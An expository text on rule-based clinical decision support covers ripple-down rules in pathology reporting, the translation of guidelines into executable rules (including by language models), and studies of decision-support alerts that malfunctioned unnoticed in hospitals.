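The first rule is unchanged, so patients who don't take thyroxine get the same comment as before. An exception can affect only patients who would otherwise have received the comment it corrects, so the pathologist can add one without knowing the rest of the knowledge base. MYCIN's engineers had to rerun a library of old cases to find the unintended effects of a rule change on other cases.

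The program checks that the new condition separates the two cases, but not that it makes medical sense. Age would also have separated them, but a condition based on age would have given everyone over 60 advice about thyroxine. The original version also compares the new case with only one stored case. Other past patients may have fallen under the same rule, and a careless exception can make their comments wrong without warning.

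The stored case partly addresses Clancey's complaint that MYCIN's rules no longer included the reasons behind them. A later pathologist can see which patient made an exception necessary, but she still has to work out the physiological explanation herself.

Gaines and Compton report that developers rebuilding GARVAN-ES1 with this method could add about ten rules an hour. The rebuilt version had about 550 rules, which were simpler than the original ones.

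### Several comments on one report

The original method gives only one comment per report, but an arterial blood gas report, for example, may need one comment on the blood's acidity and another on its oxygen. With five possible comments on acidity and four on oxygen, a pathologist would have to write up to 20 combined comments instead of nine separate ones.

Kang, Preston and Compton describe a version without this restriction in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*. The program tests all the top-level rules instead of stopping at the first that applies, then follows the exceptions to each one and reports every conclusion it reaches. To remove a wrong comment without replacing it, the pathologist adds a "stopping rule", an exception with no conclusion.

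A new rule could now affect many stored cases, so the program checks more of them. It shows the pathologist one stored case that the rule should not cover, and she picks a feature that excludes it. The program discards any others that feature excludes, then shows her one of the remaining cases, and the process repeats until none are left. In practice, experts usually produced a precise enough rule after seeing two or three cases.

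Edwards, Compton and colleagues (1997), in *Towards Clinically Useful Expert Systems in Critical Care*, built a blood-gas system both ways from the same 262 cases:

| | One comment per report | Several comments per report |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 184 | 109 |
| Conditions in all rules | 442 | 262 |
| Different comments | 129 | 22 |
| Accuracy on the last 50 cases | 30% | 84% |

The newer version learned much faster because a correction to the oxygen comment applied regardless of the comment on acidity. It still got about one case in six wrong at that stage, so a pathologist would have had to keep checking its output.

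### PEIRS at St Vincent's

The Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System (PEIRS) used the original, single-comment method. It ran in the chemical pathology department at St Vincent's from 1991 to 1995. The system needed a programmer only to set up the data at the start. A pathologist then wrote all the rules as part of his ordinary duties, without a knowledge engineer.

He wrote about 200 rules before the system went into use and added the rest while it was running. It had over 950 after nine months and, as Edwards and colleagues report, over 2,100 after four years, so the rate of additions slowed. The rules covered thyroid tests, blood gases, heart enzymes and a range of hormones. Menzies puts the coverage at 20% of human biochemistry, the accuracy at 99% and the upkeep at a few minutes a day.

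The work fitted the department's routine. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, the laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, and PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of them. Before PEIRS, pathologists had to write any specific comment themselves or pick one from a list. With PEIRS, they checked a ready-made comment and corrected it if necessary. The data were already in the computer, so nobody had to type in findings, as users of INTERNIST-1 and QMR did. Edwards and colleagues found that the pathologists accepted the system only because its rules could follow local protocols.

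PEIRS went out of use when the hospital installed a new information system that could not send cases to it or receive its interpretations. The cause was not reluctant users or the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, since the knowledge base was large, accurate and easy to maintain. Unlike MYCIN, which never had a connection to the hospital's data, PEIRS depended on one.

### The commercial systems

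Members of the PEIRS group founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells laboratories the version that can give several comments. Pathologists at these laboratories write the rules themselves after a few days of training. At one laboratory, they added over 16,000 rules in 29 months while the system interpreted 6 million cases, or about one new rule for every 375 cases.

The company has also published the history of one knowledge base that grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. The total was at most 100 hours, or about two minutes per rule. EMYCIN's users needed about four hours per rule to build SACON.

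The comparison overstates the advantage of ripple-down rules. In the rebuilt GARVAN-ES1, a rule had only 1.3 conditions on average, because the rest of its meaning came from the rules above it. The two minutes also leave out the time the pathologist spends reading the report, seeing that the comment is wrong and working out why, which is the harder part of the job and which the laboratory pays for anyway. The hours do not include connecting the software to the laboratory's information system, which *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes as a major issue in every installation.

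The company reports that customers use over 800 knowledge bases at more than 90 sites and issue over 28 million patient reports a year. Compton owns a small share of the company, and much of the evidence on long-term use comes from the company's own documents and logs. The logs are still valuable because few developers of expert systems recorded what their users did. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) used them to show that pathologists go on adding rules for years, and that adding a rule takes no longer when the knowledge base is old or large. Its interpretation that they add rules because changes are needed is an assumption, and some of the additions may repair rules that were too crude in the first place.

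### Rules learned from the same cases

If a laboratory has thousands of interpreted reports, a program might learn the rules from them without a pathologist having to write them. Gaines wrote Induct, which produces ripple-down rules this way. It takes the most common diagnosis and looks for conditions that pick out its cases better than chance. If 20% of patients have the diagnosis and a condition selects five patients who all have it, the probability of this happening by chance is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Induct adds conditions as long as they bring a real improvement, then repeats the procedure on the exceptions and on the cases the rule does not cover.

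Gaines and Compton compared it with hand-written rules and with ID3, an earlier program that learns decision trees. All three used 8,000 thyroid cases from the Garvan Institute, with another 1,514 for testing:

| | Rules | Errors on the test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 550 | 2.8% |
| ID3 | 502 | 2.71% |
| Induct | 195 | 2.31% |

Induct classified only about seven more patients correctly than the hand-written rules, so the two methods were almost equally accurate, but they differed more clearly in size. Using all 9,514 cases, Induct produced 174 rules with 478 conditions, compared with 550 rules and 731 conditions written by hand.

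Part of the excess comes from repetition. In the thyroxine example, the exception is attached only to the rule for a high TSH with a low FTI. Another rule might handle a high TSH with a normal FTI. Without the exception, that rule will give the wrong comment for the next treated patient it covers, and the pathologist will have to enter the same knowledge again. In the several-comment version, two rules can give the same wrong comment for one patient, and both need correcting. Richards considers the problem minor in practice and reports that the commercial software repeats such corrections automatically.

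The order in which patients arrive also matters, because early cases produce the first rules and later cases are handled as exceptions to them. Kang and colleagues tested this by presenting the same cases in nine random orders. Results varied more for the single-comment version than for the several-comment version, which checks each new rule against more stored cases. A program took the expert's place, choosing features from rules that Induct had learned. A pathologist would choose with more judgment, so the experiment may exaggerate the effect of order.

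Hand-written rules do better than learned ones when data are scarce. Menzies describes an experiment on the Garvan cases in which they made far fewer errors than ID3's rules when only hundreds of examples were available. ID3 needed about 5,000 to catch up. Learning also requires cases that somebody has already interpreted. In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues obtained consistent interpretations for a related experiment by running cases through GARVAN-ES1 itself, so the learning program was partly recovering knowledge that experts had already put into rules. A pathologist can also add a feature that the database lacks, such as the number of weeks since treatment began, which no program can learn from the existing columns.

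Learned rules also go out of date. Gaines and Compton divided 43,472 cases, from late 1979 to early 1990, into eight successive blocks. Rules learned from the first block were wrong for 4.3% of cases in the second block and 14.1% in the fifth. The largest disturbance came in 1984, when the hospital changed its procedures at the start of the expert system project, making older cases a poorer guide to new ones.

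### Errors that nobody notices

Ripple-down rules improve only when an expert recognizes that a comment is wrong. At St Vincent's, a pathologist checked the comments. Pacific Knowledge Systems reports that its customers now issue over 80% of their patient-specific reports without human validation. This saves a lot of work, but it also removes most of the opportunities to find errors.

Compton and colleagues tried to make the program flag cases unlike those it had already processed. For each path through the rules, the program records the values from earlier cases, such as the range of ages, and issues a warning when a new patient falls outside them. A program that infers pregnancy from a hormone level would issue a warning the first time the patient was male. When the researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand, the warnings caught every error, but in about 40% of cases they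 were unnecessary.

Larger tests with simulated experts were less favorable. The warnings missed some errors, partly because the program checks each value separately. If earlier cases on the same path included pregnant women of 30 and non-pregnant women of 70, it will not warn about a pregnant woman of 70.

The warnings also would not reliably detect a change in medical opinion, because the patients would look the same as before. If a new guideline lowers the TSH level at which doctors should offer treatment, somebody who knows about it has to reject the old comment wherever it appears. In the strict form of the method, they add exceptions and never rewrite the original rules. Menzies points out two further gaps. The method offers no way to resolve disagreements between experts, so one pathologist can overrule another's comment just by being on duty. It also doesn't cover how to maintain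 the terms used in the rules. Other software defines a "high" TSH, so a change there can make sound rules give wrong comments, as the change of units did in the toy system.

### From the laboratory to the bedside

Edwards and colleagues expected the several-comment version to help clinicians in intensive care soon, with the rules built into the blood-gas analyzer. This is the easiest use outside the laboratory, because the machine supplies the data and a specialist can judge the comment immediately. In general diagnosis, clinicians would again have to enter the data themselves, which hampered QMR. The correct diagnosis may also not be known until weeks later, and nobody has the job of reviewing every conclusion, so the program would receive few corrections and some of them would be wrong.

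Medication review is a more promising extension. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that over 1,200 pharmacists have used Medscope, an Australian system that applies the method to drug problems, and that Medscope finds more potential problems than pharmacists do. Prescriptions, like laboratory results, arrive as structured data, and a pharmacist reads the advice before acting on it. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* leaves open whether experts in other fields would keep adding rules for years as the pathologists have. The method has so far relied heavily on personal contact to spread. In all but one of the known industrial applications, someone who had already worked with ripple-down rules promoted their use.

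## ASTI and Arden Syntax: turning written guidelines into executable rules

The pathologists who built PEIRS wrote its rules one case at a time. A clinical guideline contains knowledge that a panel of experts has already agreed on and written down, but the panel writes for clinicians, who can fill in whatever the text leaves out. To make a program follow the guideline, somebody has to turn each recommendation into conditions that a computer can test against a patient's record, and that involves medical decisions the panel never made.

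### Translating one recommendation

NICE advises doctors to consider an urgent CT scan for people with certain signs of possible pancreatic cancer. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, had a language model turn this advice into a rule. In plain English, the rule is:

- If the patient is at least 60, and has weight loss, and has at least one of diarrhoea, back pain, abdominal pain, nausea, vomiting, constipation or new-onset diabetes, then consider an urgent CT scan.

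The rule matches the text closely, but a hospital could not run it until someone had made several more decisions:

| Part of the recommendation | What the translator has to decide |
|---|---|
| "Consider" | Whether the program should interrupt the physician or only list the scan as an option |
| "Urgent" | How many days the hospital has to do the scan |
| Weight loss | How much, over what period, and whether the patient's word is enough |
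| Back pain, constipation and so on | Whether a complaint from two years ago still counts |
| New-onset diabetes | How recent the diagnosis must be |
| Not mentioned | What to do if nobody has recorded the patient's weight, or if the patient has just had a scan |

These decisions change which patients the rule covers. Suppose a 64-year-old woman with back pain has gone from 70 kg to 66 kg in three months, a loss of just under 6%. She qualifies for the scan if the translator sets the threshold at 5%, but not at 10%. Missing weights are easy to overlook because the programming language handles them by default. The language Gupta and colleagues used treats any fact missing from the record as false, so a patient who hasn't been weighed counts as having lost no weight.

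### Missing steps and conflicting advice

Some guidelines leave out details that a translator needs to write executable rules. In *PathWISE*, Abioye, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined five cancer pathways, the flowcharts that show English hospitals and general practitioners how to refer and investigate patients. The lung pathway refers to a "high risk of lung cancer" without giving a threshold. Its designers also marked the treatment deadlines at days 28 and 49 with red boxes but wrote no rule explaining what the color required.

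Guidelines also leave out steps that every physician knows. They rarely mention that a physician can lower the dose of a drug that causes side effects, but a program that checks prescriptions will flag the lower dose unless somebody adds a rule allowing it. The order of steps can be just as hard to extract. NICE recommends a CT scan of the pancreas before draining a blocked bile duct, so the program has to check whether anyone has drained the duct or plans to. The language model that Gupta and colleagues used consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate procedure.

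Translating several guidelines into rules carries over the conflicts between them. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) compared the rules in 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that also protect the heart and kidneys. They found 37 pairs of rules with opposite advice for exactly the same patients. For example, patients with very poor kidney function would continue the drug under one rule and stop it under another.

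Far more pairs, 2,442, conflicted only in patients who met the conditions of both rules. For example, one rule recommends the drug for diabetes with kidney disease, and another forbids it for patients with symptoms of low blood pressure. Most physicians would let the warning override the recommendation, so not all of these conflicts are disagreements between the specialist societies. But a program that contains both rules needs an instruction about which takes priority, and a society writing a guideline on a single disease has little reason to include one.

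### How ASTI generates its criticisms

ASTI, a French project, built a program that checks a general practitioner's prescription against guidelines and explains any conflict it finds. *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* (Lamy, Ebrahiminia and colleagues, 2010) describes the third version, which covers French national guidelines on high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, smoking, abnormal blood fats and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat).

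The previous version worked out which drugs the guideline recommended for the patient and raised an alert if the physician had chosen something else. It detected departures from the guidelines well but could not explain what was wrong with the physician's choice. One recommendation shows why that is difficult. In early type 2 diabetes, the guideline recommends metformin first and an alpha-glucosidase inhibitor, which slows the digestion of starch, as the second choice. This single sentence leads to three different criticisms:

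| | Physician prescribes metformin | Physician prescribes the inhibitor | Physician prescribes another drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient needs first-line treatment | No criticism | The inhibitor is a second-line drug; metformin comes first | This drug is not recommended; metformin comes first |
| Patient needs second-line treatment | No criticism | No criticism | This drug is not recommended; metformin comes first and the inhibitor second |

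To avoid writing every criticism by hand, the team divided the work between people and software:

1. A developer enters each recommendation in one of three forms: prescribe these treatments in this order, do not prescribe this treatment, or these treatments are increasingly effective.
2. For an ordered list, the developer adds two short texts for each line of treatment. One explains why it would be wrong to prescribe that line too early, and the other gives the advice for a patient who has reached it.
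3. The software generates a rule for every combination in which the physician prescribes a treatment from a later line than the patient needs. It counts any drug not on the list as the last line.
4. When a prescription triggers a rule, the software joins the explanation for the drug prescribed to the advice for the patient's stage. It then lists the treatments that would trigger no rule.

The program determines the stage from the patient's treatment history. For instance, if metformin has failed or caused side effects, the patient moves to the second line. A recommendation with *N* lines of treatment produces *N*(*N* + 1)/2 rules, so the diabetes example, with two lines, produces three rules, and a recommendation with four lines produces ten. Across the five guidelines, 130 recommendations became 403 rules. When a maintainer changes a recommendation, the software can regenerate all the rules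 that depend on it.

The developers also wrote eight generic recommendations to cover what the guidelines left unstated, such as continuing a treatment that works or lowering the dose of a drug that the patient tolerates poorly. Some needed exceptions, such as for bupropion, a drug that helps people stop smoking. Lowering its dose is not useful because it works only within a narrow range of doses.

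ASTI read most of its data from the electronic record, but physicians had to enter how well earlier treatments had worked and whether the patient had tolerated them. The team left out some recommendations because the record lacked the necessary data. For example, the smoking guideline advises against hypnosis, but French prescriptions had no code for it.

### Redrawing the rules as decision trees

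The team tested ASTI in three ways. First, they wrote 202 clinical cases and tried several prescriptions on each, including every treatment the guideline recommended and five random treatments it did not recommend. This produced 2,392 test cases, and the program passed them all by the end of development. Passing them is limited evidence that the program was accurate, because the developers had used the same cases to find and fix errors. A developer who misread the guideline could also have written the same mistake into both the rule and the test.

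In the second method, the team chose a few values for each patient characteristic, such as ages 14, 18, 35 and 75, and ran the program on nearly every combination, so no one had to think of the right cases to test. They then used C4.5, a successor to ID3, to summarize the results as a decision tree. Each path through the tree described a type of patient and ended in the treatments that ASTI would accept. The developers compared these paths with the guideline.

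The tree for abnormal blood fats showed that ASTI treated fibrates as less effective than statins for every patient. This is true for high cholesterol but not for high triglycerides. If a statin had failed in a patient with high triglycerides, ASTI would have flagged a fibrate prescription as a mistake. The developers corrected the rule by limiting it to high cholesterol. They could not use the method for high blood pressure because the number of combinations would have made the tree too large to read.

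Third, a physician compared the knowledge bases with the original guidelines, reading each recommendation in ordinary language. This review led to two corrections for blood fats, three changes for diabetes and three for high blood pressure, including one for diabetic patients with kidney failure.

When medical opinion changed on glitazones, another group of diabetes drugs, the team updated ASTI in a few hours. They modified two rules and spent most of the time revising and rerunning the tests. This is encouraging, but it was one small update by the people who had built the system. Lamy and colleagues were still planning a trial to test whether ASTI changed what physicians prescribed.

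### Arden Syntax and the curly braces

ASTI's rules worked with one French record system. Arden Syntax, a standard language for medical rules that dates from 1989, was meant to let hospitals exchange them. Its name comes from the conference centre in New York State where researchers drafted it, and the standards body HL7 now maintains it. An author writes the knowledge for one decision in a text file called a medical logic module. Xie and Du's collection includes a rule against metformin in patients whose eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is below 30. As a module, it might look like this:

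| Part | Field | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Title and version | Metformin in kidney disease, version 2.1 |
| | Author and institution | The person and hospital that wrote the module |
| | Specialist | The person responsible for it at the hospital that uses it |
| | Date | The date of the last change |
| | Validation | Testing, research, production or expired |
| Library | Purpose, explanation, citations | Why metformin is risky in kidney disease, with references |
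| Knowledge | Evoke | A physician orders metformin |
| | Data | egfr := read last {query to the local laboratory database} |
| | Logic | If egfr is below 30, conclude true |
| | Action | Show a warning |

The library fields can hold the medical reasons that Clancey found missing from MYCIN's rules, and the maintenance fields show whom a later physician can ask about a module. But someone has to mark a module as expired, so a forgotten module stays in production no matter how old its date is.

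Everything outside the curly braces in the data field is standard and means the same in every hospital, but the text inside is a query written for one hospital's database. Before another hospital can use the module, a programmer there has to replace the query with one that finds the eGFR in that hospital's system. A library of 200 modules with three queries each would need 600 replacements. Two hospitals could also get different warnings from identical logic if one hospital's query returns only results from its own laboratory and the other's includes results from outside clinics. These problems result from what Xie and Du describe as a lack of support for shared data models.

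### What FHIR changes

FHIR, a newer HL7 standard, provides such a model. It defines common formats for items in a health record, so an eGFR arrives as an "observation" with a code, a value, a unit and a date, whichever company made the record system. Developers can refer to these items in Clinical Quality Language (CQL), which clinicians can read and software can translate into an executable form. Another standard, CDS Hooks, lets the record system call an outside program at set moments, such as when a physician opens a patient's chart, and display the advice it returns. Together, these standards replace much of the code that local programmers used to write inside the curly braces.

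They leave local staff to work out what the data mean. A hospital has to match its own laboratory codes to the standard ones. LOINC, the usual code system for laboratory tests, has separate codes for eGFR results calculated with different formulas, so a rule that looks for one code will miss results filed under another. If a physician has typed "losing weight" into a free-text note, the rule for the CT scan will not find it. FHIR also can't supply a threshold that the guideline lacks, and writing the rules still takes expert time. Abioye and colleagues cite CAREPATH, a European project for patients with several chronic diseases, in which clinical experts helped write 296 rules.

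### A respiratory knowledge base with planned updates

A Portuguese team tried to organize both the decisions people make when translating guidelines into rules and the updates that follow. *Multidisciplinary Development and Initial Validation of a Clinical Knowledge Base* (Pereira, Jácome and colleagues, 2023) describes how allergists, physiotherapists, pharmacists and other clinicians worked with data scientists and programmers from September 2018 to March 2019 on a phone app to help people manage asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

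The clinicians collected 667 recommendations from international and national guidelines. They ranked them by evidence, likely benefit and how easily an app could get the data, and kept 358, which became 405 rules. Where a guideline gave no cut-off, the team agreed on one. For example, they defined significant weight loss as at least 10% of body weight within six months, so the woman who lost 4 kg would not have met this threshold.

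The team then ran the rules on data from 728 adults in an earlier study. The rules produced 26,612 pieces of advice, with a median of 23 per person and 176 for one participant. About a third of the rules never applied, mostly because the study had not collected the necessary data, but four had logical errors that prevented them from ever applying. The developers also examined the advice for 72 participants and found that 48 of the 230 rules involved needed improvement. Most of the 48 were too general, like one that suggested relaxation exercises to everyone with asthma, whether or not they were anxious.

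The software itself failed to produce 540 pieces of advice that it should have, and produced 63 that it should not have. The causes included numbers in the wrong format and answers that differed from the expected text by a capital letter. The rules were medically sound, as they were in the toy system with the thermometers.

Pereira and colleagues propose updating the knowledge base every one or two years, since the main asthma and COPD guidelines appear annually. Between updates, a few authorized editors could fix mistakes at any time. Each major update would repeat the internal tests, and a log would record every change. *Sex differences in drugs* (Karlsson Lind, von Euler and colleagues, 2017) describes a Swedish drug database whose editors add critical safety information immediately and review every document at least every four years. This suits drug safety better than a fixed interval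 alone, because serious warnings should be added before the next scheduled update.

The Portuguese team had not carried out its plan when it published the paper. At least two updates would have been due by December 2023, nearly five years after the team finished the first version. The paper describes only that version, which was based largely on guidelines from 2018 or earlier, and leaves most of the improvements to later versions.

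### Language models as translators

Since a language model can draft hundreds of rules quickly, several groups have tested whether the drafts are correct. The three studies in the table used different standards, so their percentages do not rank the models:

| Study | Source text | Model | Who judged the result | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | NICE lung cancer guideline (56 rules) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Three clinicians | 54.8% |
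| Xie and Du | 12 Chinese guidelines (565 rules) | DeepSeek-V3.1 | One expert, who required an exact match | 80.1% |
| Abioye and colleagues | Five cancer flowcharts (182 boxes) | Claude Sonnet | The same language model | 48.9% |

The models' more common error was leaving something out of a rule that otherwise looked right. They rarely invented medical content. In Xie and Du's study, 63 of the 111 errors came from lost context. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) could become a rule for all patients because the model ignored the heading. Gupta and colleagues found rules that omitted the word "urgent", or that called for surveillance without naming the disease to watch for.

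Gupta and colleagues also tested their pancreatic cancer rules on 20 short patient descriptions. The system gave 59 of the 77 recommendations it should have given, plus 7 it should not have. Seven of the 18 omissions were of a single recommendation, which the system never gave. The researchers attribute most of the errors to the step in which the model extracted facts from the descriptions. The 20 patients triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the rest remained untested.

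The 48.9% figure for the flowcharts depends heavily on the judge. When Abioye and colleagues used Gemini for the whole process, including the judging, only 6% of the boxes passed. Both models attributed about three-quarters of the problems they found to vague wording. NHS England staff who independently reviewed the same documents listed only four cases of ambiguous content, so the models probably flagged many phrases that clinicians read without difficulty. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations* (Yan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that, in the related task of turning definitions of diseases into database searches, the documentation limited the results more than the models' ability did.

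All the programs that Abioye and colleagues generated passed the software's syntax check, even though most of the boxes had failed the audit or needed more information. If the model classified a box as impossible to compute, the system replaced the box's condition with "false", which is valid code but never applies to a patient. The system shows the clinician which conditions it could not check, so that this replacement does not hide a gap. In a test on 25 artificial patient records, the system chose the right next step for 18.

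Some groups check the rules before anyone uses them. *MedGuideX* (2026) describes a process that converts each recommendation into a decision tree, turns the tree into a short program, and tests whether the two agree. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, draft the code, then corrected it themselves using automatic audits and test cases. They compared the resulting rules with several methods in which a small language model applied the same guideline directly.

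On one benchmark, the fixed rules reached the right conclusion in 96.3% of cases, against 83.7% for the best of the other methods. On another, they led by less than half a percentage point. The small models still had to read the patient records, and the system identified the exact stage of a lung cancer in at most 32% of cases. The comparison supports fixed rules for hospitals that run small models on their own computers, but it does not show whether the strongest current models need them.

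None of these experiments measured how much clinician time the drafts save. Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, say they used language models because clinicians' time is scarce. They asked older models to write COVID-19 triage rules without a guideline and compared them with rules that senior clinicians had written. Average agreement ranged from 32% to 82%, depending on the model and the prompt. The researchers expect such drafts to reduce meetings between clinicians and developers, but they did not test this.

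Gupta and colleagues argue that a partly wrong rule is easier to fix than a missing one, which is true once a clinician has noticed the mistake. Reviewers can easily spot a missing rule by checking the list of recommendations, but they have to compare a plausible rule with the guideline word by word to notice that "urgent" has disappeared.

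## Brigham and Women's Hospital: decision-support alerts that broke unnoticed

A rule that reviewers have checked word by word can still fail years later when someone changes the software around it. PEIRS ended this way, but the loss of the whole system was hard for its users to miss. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, individual rules failed while about 200 others kept running, and two of the failures lasted more than two years.

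The rules were decision-support alerts, which show clinicians a warning or reminder in the electronic health record when certain conditions are met. An alert "fires" when it appears.

### The amiodarone alert

Amiodarone controls irregular heartbeats but often causes an underactive thyroid, so the hospital wanted patients taking it to have a TSH test every year. The alert suggested the test if a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had no TSH result from the past year. It identified the drug by an internal code, 40.

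Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, reconstructed what happened next:

1. In November 2009, the drug's code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule.
2. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so the alert still fired for them.
3. New patients got the new code, which the rule did not recognize. They would not have needed the alert until they had taken the drug for a year, so at first nothing seemed different.
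4. After that year, the number of alerts slowly fell as old patients stopped taking the drug and new ones started.

In February 2013, Adam Wright demonstrated the record system for a study comparing several such products and happened to choose this alert as his example. The alert did not appear for several test patients who had taken amiodarone for over a year without a TSH test. The hospital corrected the rule the next day, more than three years after the code had changed.

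The researchers estimated the number of missing alerts by fitting a trend to the daily counts from before and after the failure, allowing for weekends. The trend predicted 33,293 alerts for the period, but only 23,519 fired, so about 9,800 (29%) were missing. Fewer patients than that were affected, because the same alert can fire repeatedly for one patient.

### Three more failures

The team then graphed the firing of all 201 active alerts. One graph showed that an alert reminding clinicians to give two-year-olds the lead test required by Massachusetts law had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011, while similar alerts for other ages had continued normally.

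Knowledge engineers were supposed to log every edit, but their log had no entry for this rule since 2006. An automatic log showed that somebody had changed the rule, but a software fault had scrambled the details. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find the cause. Somebody had added two conditions, one for gender and one for smoking status, without specifying which values should count. The system treated both conditions as false, so the rule could never apply. The engineer may have meant to edit a different rule.

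The third failure came from a software upgrade. A programmer had tidied the code that processed reminders, which was not supposed to change how they worked. Afterwards, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed reminders for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests.

The fourth involved an alert for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking an antiplatelet drug such as aspirin. The rule identified these drugs through an external drug classification service, so that nobody had to maintain a list of them for the alert. After a server restart, a database fault made the service report that no drug was an antiplatelet, so the alert also fired for patients who were already taking one. A fixed list would have avoided this failure, but it could have gone out of date as the amiodarone code did.

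| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for amiodarone | Changed drug code | Over 3 years | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test at age two | Accidental edit | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
| All reminders | Software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Antiplatelet drug | Faulty external service | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

Users reported both surges of extra alerts almost immediately. The malfunctions that stopped alerts from appearing lasted far longer, as in the toy system when the thermometers switched to Celsius.

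### Other hospitals

The researchers emailed a survey to a professional mailing list for chief medical information officers, who oversee clinical software at American hospitals. Of the 29 who answered, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had at least one a year. They most often blamed software upgrades and changes to codes or data fields. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and only nine from testing.

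These percentages come from a small group of volunteers, so the survey shows that malfunctions also occurred outside Brigham but does not give a reliable national rate. Officers who had seen malfunctions had more reason to answer, which would make the problem look more common than it is. Undiscovered malfunctions, which nobody could report, would have the opposite effect.

For a fuller account of the causes, Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018), collected 68 malfunctions from 14 American sites, using interviews, reports from staff, firing counts and users' comments:

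| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in building a sound design | 14 | An analyst enters a minimum age of 10 instead of 16 |
| Mistake in the design | 11 | An expert lists only one type of heparin for a rule about all heparins |
| New code or term | 10 | The pharmacy adds a new brand of an epilepsy drug, and the rule does not include it |
| Defect in the record software | 10 | An import routine scrambles diagnosis codes |
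| Move between computer systems | 7 | An analyst moves an unfinished rule into the live system |
| Changed values or units | 6 | The system starts to store weight in kilograms instead of pounds |
| Failure of an external service | 4 | A drug classification service stops working |
| Text that does not match the logic | 3 | The alert describes a different group of patients from the one it fires for |
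| Rule switched on or off by mistake | 2 | Nobody switches on the flu vaccine alert in the autumn |
| Shared component | 1 | An engineer edits a list for one rule and breaks another that uses it |

Thirty-seven of the malfunctions were present from the day the alert went live, and 31 began later. Users reported 37, and analysts found 17 from counts of how often alerts fired, five from the comments users typed when they overrode an alert, and five through testing. Four were found in other ways, including Wright's demonstration. Alerts that fired when they shouldn't (33) outnumbered those that failed to fire (18), but this may only be because users notice an unwanted alert more than a missing one.

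In 30 cases, the cause was outside the rule: a new code, a changed value, an external service or a defect in the record software. Albert describes a laboratory that changed how it reported undetectable levels of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, from "0.1" to "less than 0.01". An alert about aspirin for heart attacks, meant for levels above 0.5, then fired for patients with undetectable levels, presumably because the rule could not interpret the new text. Mistakes in the lists that rules rely on can be just as hard to see. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions involving the routes by which drugs enter the body. A common mistake was to list routes, such as eye drops, that do not carry the drug through the whole body.

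The taxonomy defines a malfunction as an alert that does not work as its designers intended or expected, so a rule that correctly implements an outdated guideline may not count. The figures therefore cannot show whether more rules become wrong because of changes in software or in medicine.

### The Oregon study

Brigham had built its own record system, while most American hospitals buy theirs. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, looked for the same problem at Oregon Health & Science University, which used a system from Epic, a major vendor. Kassakian examined graphs of 226 alerts from January 2010 to July 2015 and picked out 21 with suspicious changes. Eight changes turned out to be harmless, four were malfunctions, and nine remained unexplained. Neither users nor analysts had previously identified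 any of the four:

- An alert was meant to send physicians who ordered enoxaparin, a blood thinner, to a standard set of orders. It recognized a dummy entry in the drug list. During routine maintenance, the pharmacy put the real drug on the list instead, and the alert almost stopped. When asked about it, the pharmacy staff immediately recognized their mistake, as Kassakian (2016), in *Clinical Decision Support Malfunctions*, reports.
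- A flu vaccine alert did not run for two winters because the analyst who normally switched it on was on leave both times.
- An alert about missing height measurements, needed to calculate chemotherapy doses, stopped when its department was closed in the record system. Departments there are mainly units for billing and scheduling, so one can disappear without any visible change in the clinic.
- Somebody expanded the list of drugs that would suppress an antiplatelet alert. The alert should have fired less often, but it fired at least twice as often, and nobody could explain why.

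The study covered 8,300 alert-months, where an alert-month is one alert running for one month. A hospital with 200 alerts has 2,400 alert-months a year, so at this rate it would have about one malfunction a year. If all nine unexplained changes were also malfunctions, it would have nearly four. Both figures could be too low, because the study included only alerts still active at the end and a graph of counts does not reveal every fault.

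### Finding a broken rule from its firing counts

A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, can do some of this work automatically. Suppose an alert fires 100 times on an average weekday. If the firings are independent of each other, the standard deviation is about the square root of the average, or 10. The chart sets limits three standard deviations either side of the average, at 70 and 130. Kassakian and colleagues, who used weekly and monthly totals, treated any of these patterns as a warning:

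- one count outside the limits;
- two of three consecutive counts more than two standard deviations from the average, on the same side;
- eight consecutive counts on the same side of the average;
- six or more counts that steadily rise or fall.

Applied to the invented alert, the tests would respond as follows:

| Fault | New weekday count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory changes a code and the alert stops | 0 | Warning on the first day |
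| A drug service fails and the alert fires for everyone | 380 | Warning on the first day |
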